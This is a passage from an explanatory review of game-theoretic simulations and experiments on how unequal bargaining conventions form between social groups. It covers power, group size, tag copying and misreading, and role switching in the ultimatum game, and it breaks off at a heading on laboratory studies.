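| One shirks and gets 4, the other toils and gets 6 | 10, 10 | Yes | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| Both work, but one gets 4 and the other 6 | 9, 11 | No | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| One shirks and the other toils, but each gets 5 | 11, 9 | No | 33.4% | 46.2% |
| One shirks and gets 6, the other toils and gets 4 | 12, 8 | No | 18.6% | 5.8% |

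With demands fixed in advance, the groups reached an inequitable convention from more than two thirds of the starting points. When agents could take effort into account, that share fell only to 56%. In the remaining 9% or so of these runs, one group contained both hard workers and slackers, and the other group left more of the resource to those who worked harder. Cochran and O'Connor count these among the more equitable outcomes.

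Agents who can see their partner's effort need not learn to reward it, because they can already coordinate by group. If everyone knows that one group toils and both groups get 5, each agent can reliably predict what its partner will demand, and anyone who asks for more in return for toiling gets none of the resource. An equitable rule would also avoid failed bargains, but no better than an inequitable one does.

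The figures partly reflect how many conventions of each kind there are. Every convention except complete equality, in which both work and get 5, has two mirror-image forms, depending on which group does better or works harder. Three of the resulting nine conventions are equitable, so picking one at random would produce an equitable convention a third of the time, close to the 31% in the first version. When demands are fixed, more starting points still lead to complete equality than to any other single convention, because the 33.4% for the most common kind is divided between its two forms.

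In a single population without groups, by contrast, everyone ended up working and sharing equally in 60% of runs. In another 27%, everyone demanded half, but some shirked while others worked hard. Individual bargains in these runs could be inequitable, but everyone had the same expected payoff.

Cochran and O'Connor also tested the result with agents who remember opponents' behaviour, much like those of Axtell and colleagues. With a population of ten and a memory of ten, about half of the runs ended in an equitable convention. Larger populations reached equal work and equal shares more often, which agrees with the difficulty Poza and colleagues had in producing classes among 100 agents. The agents started with no memories, which may have made equitable outcomes somewhat rarer, since that kind of start had pushed Poza and colleagues' agents away from Medium at first. When Cochran and O'Connor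 varied the payoffs under the replicator dynamics, equitable conventions never attracted more than 44% of starting points.

These percentages describe where groups first settle. Cochran and O'Connor did not calculate which convention would prevail in the very long run if agents kept making rare errors. Because their two groups are identical, each is equally likely to be the one that works hard for the smaller reward.

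## Which group ends up with the larger share?

When two groups differ only in a meaningless tag, chance determines which gets the larger share. Most real groups also differ in other ways. One may have more to fall back on if bargaining fails, or be much smaller than the other, and either difference can make one group more likely to get the larger share.

### Having less to lose

If a joint project between a professor and a graduate student fails, the professor loses little, while the student's career may depend on it. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, modelled how two such groups learn to divide the work and the credit. When they gave one group a higher disagreement payoff, that group was more likely to end up demanding High, and a larger difference in payoffs strengthened the effect. In some runs, the weaker group still got the larger share because of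 chance events early in the bargaining.

The stronger group, whose members have more to fall back on when a bargain fails, gains because they are slower to learn to lower their demands. For example, two groups might each start with 50% of members demanding High (70), 20% Medium (50) and 30% Low (30). Members of the weaker group get nothing when a bargain fails, so they average 30 from Low, 25 from Medium and 21 from High, and Low spreads among them. Members of the stronger group get 20 when a bargain fails, so they average 30 from Low but 35 from Medium or High, and Low declines among them. After four steps of the replicator dynamics, about 73% of the weaker group demand Low and 67% of the stronger group demand High. The groups are moving toward a convention that gives the stronger group 70 and the weaker group 30, although the stronger group has made no threats.

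Bruner and O'Connor also tried two other kinds of power that members of one group could have: income from elsewhere, such as other research projects, or a better alternative to bargaining, such as publishing alone. O'Connor explains in a summary of the work that each helped the group that had it.

An outside income can help a group by slowing its learning. In the example above, Low earns the weaker group 30 against an average of 24.5, so the replicator dynamics increase the proportion of the group playing Low by 22% in one step. If everyone in the group also received 100 from elsewhere, Low would earn 130 against an average of 124.5, and the proportion would grow by only 4%. This works only when people compare total payoffs. An agent who best-responds to past demands and cares only about the amount would ignore income that it receives regardless of what it demands.

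### When half is no longer worth accepting

A high enough disagreement payoff rules out some conventions, because a side does better by letting the bargain fail than by accepting a share smaller than its disagreement payoff. The equal split is therefore an equilibrium only if neither side's disagreement payoff is more than half.

A bargainer who would get 60 if bargaining failed would rather make an impossible demand than accept half. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) call this position dominant bargaining power in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*.

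Well before that point, the equal split stops being the convention that prevails in the very long run. The table shows the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70 when the weaker side gets nothing if bargaining fails. The last column comes from counting errors as Young does, with equally large samples on both sides.

| Stronger side's disagreement payoff | Conventions that can last (stronger side's share first) | Convention in the very long run |
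|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 30–70, 50–50, 70–30 | 50–50 |
| 20 to 30 | 30–70, 50–50, 70–30 | 70–30 |
| 30 to 50 | 50–50, 70–30 | 70–30 |
| 50 to 70 | 70–30 | 70–30 |
| Above 70 | None | None |

The change at 20 agrees with the Nash bargaining solution. At 20, the product that the solution maximises is 1,500 for both the equal split, (50 − 20) × 50, and the unequal one, (70 − 20) × 30.

When agents can make much finer demands, there is no such threshold. If both sides care only about the amount they receive and have disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂, the Nash solution gives the first side (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so each extra point in a side's disagreement payoff raises its share by half a point.

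### A few powerful members

Bruner and O'Connor gave every member of a group the same power, which is rarely true of real groups. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) gave more power to only a few members of one group. Their agents resembled those of Axtell and colleagues but made no errors and started with empty memories. The agents belonged to two groups of equal size, and in the main results they could demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. When a bargain failed, everyone in group A and most of group B got nothing, but a few members of B had a higher disagreement payoff.

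With five agents in each group, a single powerful member made all of B more likely to end up demanding High and less likely to end up demanding Low. One such agent had less effect in a larger population, but four in a group of 20 had an even stronger effect than one in a group of five. Members of A learned to expect high demands from the powerful agents they met, and came to expect them from everyone else in B too.

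LaCroix and O'Connor use an example with two agents to show how this begins. The first remembers demands of 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the second remembers four demands of 4. If the first agent's disagreement payoff is zero, it does best to ask for 4, and the two repeat this division forever. If its disagreement payoff is 4, it expects an average of 4.25 from asking for 5 and exactly 4 from either other demand, so it asks for 5 and the bargain fails. Its memory now contains only demands of 6, so it expects 4 whatever it asks for and chooses at random. If it asks for 6 twice in a row, the second agent gives way, and they settle on the opposite convention.

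An agent with a disagreement payoff of 4.5 never does best by asking for 4, so it is unsurprising that this payoff helped group B. But much lower disagreement payoffs also helped B, even though powerful agents with those payoffs would have accepted the smaller share once it was customary.

The advantage depends on agents treating strangers according to their group. When agents paired off permanently before their first bargain, only the powerful members of B gained. In another version, agents bargained with random partners for 100 rounds before pairing off. With a disagreement payoff of 4.5, 90% of the powerful members of B ended up demanding High, as did 31% of its other members, twice as many as when power was equal. Ordinary members of B also gained when agents remembered each partner separately, as long as agents relied on their experience of the group when they met someone new.

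A group's share also depends on how often the other group meets its powerful members. LaCroix and O'Connor gave each group four powerful members but had members of group A meet B's powerful members twice as often as they met anyone else. Group B gained the advantage, although the two groups had the same resources.

A group's convention can also favor individuals who have the weaker bargaining position. When disagreement payoffs varied within both groups, with averages of 3 and 2, the group with the higher average usually did better. Some of its members got more than the people they bargained with despite having lower disagreement payoffs. LaCroix and O'Connor see a parallel in the finding that women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework.

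These simulations show only which convention forms first, because their agents make no errors and so never leave it. A few powerful members would not have the same effect in the very long run. Under Young's method of counting errors, the equal split in this game remains stochastically stable, because the members of B who give way most easily are still those with nothing to fall back on.

### Today's gain as tomorrow's power

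A group that takes 70 in every bargain can save some of it and have more to fall back on next time. O'Connor built this into a model in which a group that gains an advantage now has a higher disagreement payoff later. One group always ended up persistently ahead, and a group that started with more power was very likely to be the one ahead.

How far an advantage grows depends on how strongly past gains affect the next bargain. Suppose each group's disagreement payoff is half of its usual share, and each new bargain immediately reaches the Nash solution. Groups that start at 70 and 30 have disagreement payoffs of 35 and 15, so they next divide the resource 60–40, then 55–45, and the gap keeps halving. Compounding therefore requires more than savings, such as conventions under which a small difference in power produces a large difference in shares. The models with only a few possible demands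 have this property, because a group that moves away from half goes all the way to 60 or 70.

### Why a minority often settles for less

Group size can matter even when everyone has the same power. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) studied two groups whose members drew partners from the whole population and could treat insiders and outsiders differently. Their strategies evolved under the replicator dynamics, and the possible demands were again 4, 5 and 6 out of 10.

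When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of runs led to equal sharing between them, and the rest favoured each group equally often. When one group made up only 1% of the population, the majority took 6 and the minority 4 in about 62% of runs. The minority took the larger share in fewer than 7%.

The difference arises because the two groups get different shares of their income from bargaining with each other. If the minority makes up 10% of the population, its members have 90% of their bargains with outsiders, while members of the majority have only 10%. Suppose bargains with insiders and outsiders yield about the same income, and switching strategies toward outsiders raises the income from those bargains by 20%. The switch raises a minority member's total income by about 18%, but a majority member's by only 2%. Under the replicator dynamics, the minority therefore adapts to the majority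 much faster than the majority adapts to it.

Before any convention has formed, the minority, who learn faster, face a mixture of demands. If demands of 4, 5 and 6 are equally common, asking for 4 brings 4 on average, asking for 5 brings 3.3 and asking for 6 brings 2, so the minority quickly learn to ask for 4. Members of the majority then meet more and more minority members who ask for 4, and slowly learn to ask for 6.

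Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann had described a Red King effect between species that benefit from each other, in which the slower-evolving species gains. The name plays on the Red Queen, the term for cases in which faster evolution is an advantage. Young's result that a group gains by sampling more past bargains has a similar cause, since agents who see more bargains react more slowly to a few unusual demands.

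*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor 2017) found the same pattern among agents who remember past opponents instead of imitating each other. A minority agent meets outsiders more often, so its memory of them fills up faster. In a population of 20 with demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, a large enough majority was almost certain to get the larger share.

### When the smaller group gains

The effect reversed in O'Connor's simulations when the demands were further apart, because of how much each demand earns against an even mixture of the three.

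| Low and High demands (out of 10) | Low earns | Medium earns | High earns | Group favoured in O'Connor's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | Majority |
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 | Majority |
| 3 and 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | Majority |
| 2 and 8 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | Minority, slightly |
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 3.3 | 3 | Minority, slightly |

When Low is below 2.5, High earns more than Low against an even mixture, so the minority, which learns quickly, moves towards High. The minority gains less from this than it loses in the other cases, because equal sharing is most common when the demands are far apart. With nine possible demands, from 10% to 90% of the resource, the minority again had a small advantage.

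O'Connor then gave the agents more realistic traits, which mostly disadvantaged the minority. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, risk aversion as O'Connor measured it made Low more attractive than High again, and the majority regained the advantage.

Suspicion of outsiders had a similar effect. In O'Connor's model, agents had some probability of demanding High from the first outsider they ever met. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a minority of 10%, raising this probability increased the share of runs that favoured the majority from 20% to about 85%. Both groups were equally suspicious, but the minority learned sooner that outsiders demand a lot, so it gave way. A previous custom of deferring to the majority had the same result. In models that combine differences in size and power, people who belong to both a minority and a less powerful group do especially badly.

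Bruner found a stronger reversal in a different game. Two people want to meet, one from a group that prefers the coffeehouse and one from a group that prefers the teahouse, and neither gets anything if they go to different places. When the coffee drinkers made up 5% of the population, the two groups came to meet at the coffeehouse in over 64% of runs. This game has no modest option that guarantees a payoff whatever the other person does. While the majority is still split between the two places, the minority, which learns faster, often does best by going to the place it prefers, and the majority follows.

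Bruner found no sign of the effect when both groups adapted at the same speed, with the same fraction of each switching to the best reply in every period. The effect also weakened when agents misjudged which group a partner belonged to. With a minority of 25%, it persisted only if agents identified their partner's group correctly more than 95% of the time. Below that level of accuracy, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely.

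The minority's disadvantage persisted when the groups were socially separated. If people deal more with their own group, members of both groups meet fewer outsiders, but in a population split 20% to 80%, minority members still meet outsiders four times as often as majority members do. Unequal conventions formed just as often as without separation, but they hurt the minority less because fewer of its bargains were with the majority.

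In Bruner's equations, one group adapts faster than the other only because people also bargain within their own group. If landlords dealt only with tenants, each group would earn all its income from the other, whatever their sizes, so the difference in speed would disappear. In a model where individuals have memories, a small group of landlords would still learn faster, since each landlord would take part in more bargains than each tenant.

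### Challenging a convention on purpose

Group size has a different effect on conventions that already exist. In Young's model, agents depart from a convention by accident. *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2010) assumes instead that they do so on purpose. Its agents usually make the best reply, but occasionally one insists on terms it would prefer as the convention. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles had in mind, for example, an employer locking out workers who ask for too much. No agent offers worse terms for itself by mistake.

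Whether people deviate from a convention at random or deliberately, to get a larger share, makes little difference in the demand game, because the errors that overturn a convention most easily there are already demands for a larger share. It matters in games where any mismatch leaves both sides with nothing, as in Young's example of property in marriage. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three possible contracts, which pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. In the very long run, a population with random errors spends most of its time at 12 and 20, where each side gets a third of its highest possible payoff. If deviations are deliberate, it spends most of its time at 5 and 60, the contract with the highest product of payoffs.

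The smaller group has the advantage when deviations are deliberate. The other side changes its reply only if a certain fraction of a group deviates at about the same time, which is far more likely in a small group. If 40% must deviate and each member does so with a probability of 10%, at least four members of a group of ten will deviate together about 1.3% of the time. The chance that at least 40 members of a group of 100 will do so is less than one in a hundred trillion.

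In the demand game, the long-run shares are inversely proportional to group size when both sides care only about the amount they receive and demands can differ by very small amounts. A group three times as large as the other would get a quarter of the resource. Group size has no such effect in Young's own model, because his agents respond to a sample of past bargains, and the size of that sample does not depend on the number of people.

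*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) applies the idea to rich and poor. Both sides get nothing unless they agree on either an equal or an unequal contract. For example, the equal contract might pay each side 50, while the unequal one pays the rich 70 and the poor 20. The unequal contract is then wasteful, since it produces 90 in total instead of 100. The table shows how many people must deviate to end each convention when there are 100 rich people.

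| Kind of deviation | Number of poor | To end the unequal convention | To end the equal convention | Convention in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 29 rich | 42 poor | Equal |
| Random | 300 | 29 rich | 72 rich | Equal |
| Deliberate | 100 | 59 poor | 72 rich | Equal |
| Deliberate | 300 | 175 poor | 72 rich | Unequal |

With random errors, the unequal convention ends when 29 of the rich mistakenly offer equal terms, and having more poor people only makes the equal convention harder to end. With deliberate deviations, the unequal convention ends only when 175 of the poor demand equal terms at about the same time. In this case, it prevails in the long run once the poor outnumber the rich by more than about 1.22 to 1. A less wasteful or less unequal contract would persist with a smaller majority of poor people.

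Hwang and colleagues also allow deviations to be partly accidental and partly intentional. People deviate in their own favour with probability ε and against their own interest with probability ε to the power ι, where ι measures how deliberate they are. In the example with 300 poor people, the unequal convention prevails only if ι is above 2.5. If one person in 100 deviates in their own favour, this means that fewer than one in 100,000 deviate against their own interest.

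Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary as evidence that people deviate more often toward the option they prefer. Subjects departed from the best reply in about 21% of decisions when the best reply was the option they liked less, but in only about 2% when they preferred it. These figures correspond to an ι of about 2.4, slightly below the value the example requires.

In an earlier version of the theory, class size depends on social mobility. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2013) argue in *Institutional Persistence and Change* that barriers to leaving the poor class make it larger, which helps unequal conventions last. Their main historical case is South Africa, where black gold miners' real wages did not rise between 1910 and 1970. A wave of strikes began in the early 1970s, and many employers raised wages and promoted black workers before the political negotiations of 1990.

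The South African case fits the claim that the disadvantaged group brings about the change. It fits less well with the claim that large groups struggle to do so, since the disadvantaged were by far the larger group. The model assumes that each person decides independently whether to deviate, but South African workers had unions and community organisations that coordinated their protests at least loosely. If a strike call can bring out thousands of people on the same day, a large group no longer has to wait for the unlikely event that enough members independently deviate at once.

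### Two opposite effects of size

Small groups change more quickly in both kinds of model, but in different directions. The cultural Red King effect occurs before a convention exists, when a minority adapts quickly to opponents who make varied demands, usually by asking for little. In models of deliberate deviation, a small group is more likely to produce enough deviations at once to end an established convention, and every deviation is assumed to be a demand for better terms.

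Which group ends up with the larger share therefore depends on which way the small group moves when it moves first. The exceptions on both sides follow the same rule. A minority gains from learning quickly when High is the better reply to a mixed crowd, and it also gains from going straight to the coffeehouse. When mismatched proposals leave both sides with nothing and deviations are random, a small group loses by changing easily, because a few of its members can give the advantage away by accident.

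The time span also matters. In some simulations, O'Connor let agents make random errors and measured how long the population spent near each convention. The majority still did better when the demands were close together and worse when they were far apart, so the advantage from learning speed can outlast the first convention. In large groups, deliberate deviation may take far longer to have any effect, unless people coordinate or respond mainly to a few neighbours.

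Learning speed alone therefore can't easily explain why a small elite takes most of the resource, since it would usually have favoured the larger class. The elite more plausibly began with greater power. Once the unequal convention exists, the size of the poorer class can help preserve it, as long as its members act separately.

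## How much movement between groups brings equal splits back?

In the models so far, a tag is usually permanent and visible to everyone, but real group boundaries are looser. Someone can change their tag by picking up the accent of another social class. A stranger can misjudge a person's religion. A farmer can rent out a field one year and rent one from someone else the next, which changes their role in the bargain but not their tag. Modellers have simulated changeable and misread tags in the demand game, but most simulations of people taking turns in a role use the ultimatum game.

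### Copying the other group's tag

*Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games* (Popa-Wyatt, Mühlenbernd and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 Blues and 50 Reds who can demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10. When a bargain fails, a Red gets nothing, while a Blue gets a disagreement payoff that the modellers set between 0 and 4. Blues start with a blue tag and Reds with a red one. Each agent has one demand for blue-tagged partners and another for red-tagged partners, both random at first. In every round, each agent bargains with all the others. It then compares earnings with a member of its own group, and whichever of the two earned less may copy the other's tag and demands.

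In one version, tags never change. In the other, each agent also has a 2% chance per round of meeting an agent from either group and copying its tag, regardless of how well that agent has done.

When tags were permanent, everyone read them correctly, and Blues had a disagreement payoff of 3, Blues took the larger share in 75% of 200 runs and the groups shared equally in only 22.5%. When agents could copy tags, equal splits became much more common at every level of Blue power, especially when power was unequal. A 10% chance of copying gave similar results.

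A 2% chance per round of copying someone's tag adds up over many rounds. After 50 rounds, about 64% of agents have copied a tag at least once, and about half of the tags they copy come from the other group.

To see why copying helps, suppose Blues are starting to take 6 from Reds, while each group shares equally among its own members. A Red then gets 4 from Blues and 5 from Reds, or 4.5 on average. If this Red acquires a blue tag, Blues ask it for only 5. It gains nothing if it still asks blue-tagged partners for 4, but if it asks them for 5, it gets 5 from everybody. Other Reds then copy its tag and its demands, and once both groups have the same tag, Blues can no longer tell whom to ask for 6.

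The disguise therefore helps Reds only if they also demand more. This combination is easy to find in the early rounds, when many Reds still ask for 5. In some runs, Reds stopped asking for 5 before they had all taken the blue tag. Everyone then looked the same, but Blues kept asking for 5 and Reds for 4. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues regard this as an artefact, because occasional random demands would reintroduce the demand for 5 among Reds. Still, every run began with random demands, so the results show more directly that copying prevents a discriminatory convention than that it ends an existing one.

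Another exception, which is harder to dismiss, arose in some runs when everyone had the same tag but Blues asked everybody for 6 and Reds asked everybody for 4. With a disagreement payoff of 3, a Blue gets 6 from Reds and 3 from failed bargains with other Blues, an average of 4.5. It would average only 4 if it asked for less. Reds get 4 from everyone and would lose by asking for more. The pattern can last if the Blues' disagreement payoff is above about 2. Nobody can see who is a Blue, but agents learn their demands only from their own group, so the two groups keep making different demands.

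### Whose tag can change

Popa-Wyatt and colleagues also tested versions in which only one group could copy tags. When only Reds could copy tags, equal splits were likely and the groups often stopped looking different. When only Blues could, Blues usually ended up with the larger share.

A Blue has no reason to look like a Red. Under the convention just described, a Blue averages 5.5. If it wore a red tag, Blues would demand 6 from it and Reds would demand 5, while it would still demand 5 from Blues and 6 from Reds. Every bargain would fail, leaving it with 3. Other Blues would not copy it, so the blue tag would stay exclusive. Freedom to change tags helps Blues as a group, because they can settle on a mark of their own and recognize Reds by their permanent tag.

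So the weaker group's freedom to change tags is what restores equal splits. A Red with a blue tag still gets nothing when a bargain fails, so the groups can come to share equally even though one remains more powerful. No agent in these simulations fully joins the other group by acquiring its disagreement payoff, as someone might by becoming rich.

### When others misread a tag

In a second model, agents can't choose their tags, but partners sometimes see the wrong one. Blues have a disagreement payoff of 3. Each row of the table combines two sets of 100 runs that differ only in which label belongs to which group.

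| Who looks like the other group, and how often | Equal split between groups | Blues get the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.5% | 75% |
| Reds, 25% of the time | 40.5% | 57% |
| Reds, 50% of the time | 49% | 48.5% |
| Reds, 75% of the time | 84% | 4% |
| Blues, 25% of the time | 86% | 11.5% |
| Blues, 50% of the time | 95.5% | 1.5% |
| Both groups, 25% of the time | 96% | 2.5% |

Mistaking Blues for Reds does far more to restore equal splits than mistaking Reds for Blues. With changeable tags, the Reds' flexibility was what mattered. The pattern reverses because the two mistakes have different effects. When a Blue mistakes a Red for a Blue, it asks for 5 instead of 6, the Red still asks for 4, and the bargain succeeds. When a Red mistakes a Blue for a Red, it asks for 5 while the Blue asks for 6, and the bargain fails.

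The payoffs can also be used to estimate roughly how often the groups can be confused before an established convention breaks down. If Reds look like Blues a fraction *q* of the time, a Red who asks blue-tagged partners for 5 gets 10*q*/(1 + *q*) on average, compared with 4 for the usual demand. The higher demand is better once *q* exceeds two thirds. If instead Blues look like Reds a fraction *q* of the time, a Blue who asks red-tagged partners for 6 gets 6/(1 + *q*), and one who asks for 5 gets (5 + 5*q* − 2*q*²)/(1 + *q*). The lower demand is better once *q* exceeds about 22%. Both thresholds fit the simulations, in which the Blues' advantage nearly disappeared when Reds looked like Blues 75% of the time, and became rare when Blues looked like Reds only 25% of the time.

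The mutual information between tag and group can't fully explain the results, because it also matters which group the errors concern. Popa-Wyatt, Mühlenbernd and Wyatt (2023) had suggested in an earlier version of the paper that all their results depend on this quantity, which measures how much an observer learns about someone's group from their tag. With two groups of equal size, it is 1 bit if the tag is always right and 0 if it is useless. The tag carries about 0.55 bits when a quarter of Blues' appearances are wrong, and only 0.31 bits when half of Reds' are. Yet Blues got the larger share in 11.5% of runs in the more informative case and 48.5% in the less informative one.

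Errors could also arise if Reds deliberately ignored the tag and treated Blues as they treat each other. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues compare this to protest movements whose members refuse to defer to a dominant group. Reds who ignored the tag would lose their bargains with Blues until Blues lowered their demands, so a Red who did this alone would only lose out.

They also mention anonymous auditions and job applications, which hide identity without requiring anyone to change how they look or speak. The table gives some reason for caution about such partial measures, because when Reds passed for Blues half the time, Blues still got the larger share in nearly half the runs.

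### Tags that come in degrees

In a third model, Popa-Wyatt and colleagues gave each agent a tag between 0 and 1, because skin colour, accent and signs of age or class vary by degrees. Blues' tags started in the lower half of the range and Reds' in the upper half. Each agent also had a fixed tolerance, 0.5 on average, and treated another agent as an insider if their tags differed by less than its tolerance. It made one demand of insiders and another of outsiders.

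Agents copied only successful members of their own group, and each moved its tag just a tenth of the way towards the tag it copied. An agent with a tag of 0.1 who copied a tag of 0.8 would move to 0.17. Blues again had a disagreement payoff of 3.

At the end of 100 runs, Popa-Wyatt and colleagues compared the average distance between a Blue's tag and a Red's with the average distance between any two agents' tags. The groups mostly shared equally if they had become similar by this measure, but Blues were more likely to get the larger share if the groups remained far apart. Equal sharing did not require the groups to become identical. If the highest Blue tag is 0.4 and the lowest Red tag is 0.6, in-group copying can never bring the two groups closer than 0.2, but most agents would still treat an agent whose tag differs from theirs by 0.2 as one of their own kind.

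This is weaker evidence than the other two models provide. Similarity and equality were both outcomes of the same run, so the comparison does not show how much the similarity contributed to the equality. A few runs also reached neither outcome, even though Popa-Wyatt and colleagues required only two thirds of each group to behave in line with an outcome for it to count.

### Which markers suit a powerful group

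If a powerful group loses its advantage when tags are changeable and unreliable, it benefits from tags that are reliable and hard to change. *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why race became so important in capitalist societies. Racial markers are inherited, fairly easy to see and hard to change.

Their models have the same basic design, with demands of a third, a half and two thirds. In one, each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of switching to a random tag and random demands, which comes to about three switches per agent over 3,000 rounds. This switching greatly reduced discrimination between agents with different tags, and reduced it further if agents could also copy the tags of successful members of their own group. The powerful group earned less from its bargains with the other group than it did when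 tags were permanent.

In another version, 1% of the time agents looked to the other group for someone to copy, and copying meant taking on both that agent's tag and its demands. Discrimination between tags disappeared. The more powerful one group was, the more of the population ended up with its tag.

That result partly reflects how Kofi Bright and colleagues measured discrimination. They counted high demands in bargains between agents with different tags, so a population in which everyone has the same tag counts as free of discrimination by definition. They mention runs in which everyone had the same tag but the originally powerful agents all demanded High and the others all demanded Low, much like the exception among the Blues and Reds. A second measure, which counted high demands against agents with a different tag as a share of all bargains, showed the same trends but would also miss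 these cases.

Kofi Bright and colleagues then let powerful agents learn which of two markers to use. One always identified members of the weaker group, while the other sometimes made them look like insiders. The less reliable the second marker was, the fewer powerful agents used it, especially when they had more power. Discrimination did not decline, because they switched to the reliable marker. Making one marker less reliable may therefore have little effect on discrimination if another is available, though it can greatly reduce discrimination if there is no other.

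In their historical examples, people protected such markers. Colonial sumptuary laws stopped members of subordinate racial groups from wearing clothes and jewellery associated with higher status. The American "one-drop rule" classified anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, which removed doubt about people of mixed descent and kept the children of white slave owners from inheriting their fathers' status. The philosopher Charles Mills had noted that religion was less useful as a marker because people could convert.

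The simulations support the claim that powerful groups gain from such markers and can learn to use them without planning to. They are weaker evidence about capitalism, since they contain no firms, wages or capital and would apply equally well to a caste society. Kofi Bright and colleagues imagine test scores replacing race. Scores would be as visible, permanent and heritable as race if employers could look up everyone's childhood scores, nobody could retake the tests, and good scores depended on schools that only successful parents could get their children into.

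### Taking turns in a role

When people alternate between roles, Young's theorem on mixing implies an advantage for the equal split only in the very long run, and an unequal convention can last until then. Simulations of the ultimatum game show that the rule for exchanging roles also matters.

In *Adaptive role switching promotes fairness in networked ultimatum game* (2013), Wu, Fu and colleagues placed 1,000 agents on a network where a few had many neighbours and most had few. Each agent had an amount it would offer as proposer and a minimum it would accept as responder. Neighbours played once per generation, and agents tended to copy neighbours who earned more per bargain, with small random changes.

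The two neighbours' roles depended on their previous bargain. If the responder had accepted the offer, the proposer kept the role with probability γ. If the responder had refused, they swapped roles with the same probability.

| γ | Rule for the next bargain | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Roles are random | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | A refusal usually costs the proposer the role | 0.31 | 0.33 |
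| 1 | A refusal always costs the proposer the role | Close to half | Close to half |

Random roles give everyone the same chance of proposing, but proposers still kept about 95% of the resource. Agents averaged a little under half only because they were proposers about half the time. (In an experiment described in *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, subjects who played both roles at once also accepted low offers.)

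Offers rose when a proposer could lose its role if its offer was refused. A proposer who offered too little lost the current bargain and then had to respond to the other agent's offer. When γ is 1, agents whose offers are always accepted never lose the role. The fairest population in the model could therefore be one in which neighbours rarely swap roles, because the threat of losing the role is enough to keep offers high.

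Wu and colleagues also gave one neighbour a lasting advantage in who proposes. At the strongest setting they examined, an agent with twice as many neighbours as its partner proposed 97% of the time, and offers were very low. Well-connected proposers could tolerate refusals from some neighbours, and their success led others to copy them. When the poorly connected agent proposed 97% of the time instead, offers settled at a moderate level, below half. Li, Gao and colleagues (2013), in *Degree-based assignation of roles in ultimatum games on scale-free networks*, likewise found higher offers when poorly connected agents proposed more often, but for one of their two types of agent, the result depended on how the researchers calculated earnings.

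Fair offers can survive even without an exchange of roles if the same partners keep meeting. In the simplified ultimatum game of Mandal and colleagues, a proposer can offer either half or some smaller amount, say 10%. If partners meet only once, a responder who would accept 10% does as well against fair proposers as one who insists on half. Such responders can become common, and proposers then do better by making low offers.

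Repeated meetings change this if proposers offer whatever the responder demanded last time. Suppose a pair expects to meet ten times. A responder who insists on half gets half every time, while one who settles for 10% gets half in the first meeting and 10% afterwards, an average of 14%. A proposer who always offers 10% gets nothing from a responder who insists on half. Both sides then have a reason to keep the equal split, even though they never swap roles.

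## Do people in laboratories behave as the models predict?

To test the models' central claim, experimenters have people with the same options and payoffs bargain for money, either as one pool or as two groups, and check whether the two groups come to treat each other unequally. In several experiments the groups did, but mostly in games where people had no stable or attractive way to share equally.

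### Dividing a dollar

For *On the Origin of Convention* (1995), Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues recruited 172 students at Texas A&M University for 14 sessions. In each round, every subject met a random, anonymous partner, and each picked one of three ways to divide a dollar: 60–40, 50–50 or 40–60. The pair got the money only if both picked the same division. This rule is stricter than the demand game's, because asking for too little also leaves both with nothing.

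In two sessions, seven "row" players bargained only with seven "column" players. The groups could have settled on 60–40, but subjects chose the equal split about 79% of the time in the first five rounds and every time in the last five. They may have reasoned that half was the obvious choice, or they may already have had a habit of sharing equally. Models that start agents with random demands leave out both possibilities.

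In the other twelve sessions, anyone who asked for 60 got at least 30 cents, whatever the partner did. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with the row player's first.

| | Asks for 60 | Asks for 50 | Asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asks for 60** | 30, 30 | 30, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Asks for 50** | 0, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Asks for 40** | 40, 60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both groups had the same guarantee, so it favoured neither, but it made the equal split risky. Asking for 50 paid more than asking for 60 only if more than 60% of partners also asked for 50.

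| Guarantee for asking for 60 | Who met whom | Sessions | Choices of 50 in the first five rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two groups of seven | 2 | 79% | Equal split in both |
| 30 cents | One pool of eight | 4 | 12% | No convention |
| 30 cents | Two groups of seven | 8 | 21% | 60–40 in five, no convention in three |

In the single pools, about three quarters of subjects ended up asking for 60 and the rest for 40. The replicator dynamics predict a similar mixture, with 86% asking for 60. Subjects earned about 35 cents a round, well short of the 50 they would have earned by sharing equally. When there were two groups, most sessions ended with one group regularly asking for 60 and the other for 40.

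In this experiment, therefore, separate groups produced inequality only when the guarantee also drew subjects away from the equal split at the start. Column players got the larger share in all five unequal sessions. If both roles were equally likely to get the larger share, one of them would get it in all five sessions about one time in 16.

Session length also mattered. Van Huyck and colleagues suspected that some groups had run out of time after 45 rounds, so they planned later sessions with 70. In one of these, a 60–40 convention formed only after round 45. In another, the groups still had no convention at the end.

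### Red and blue players

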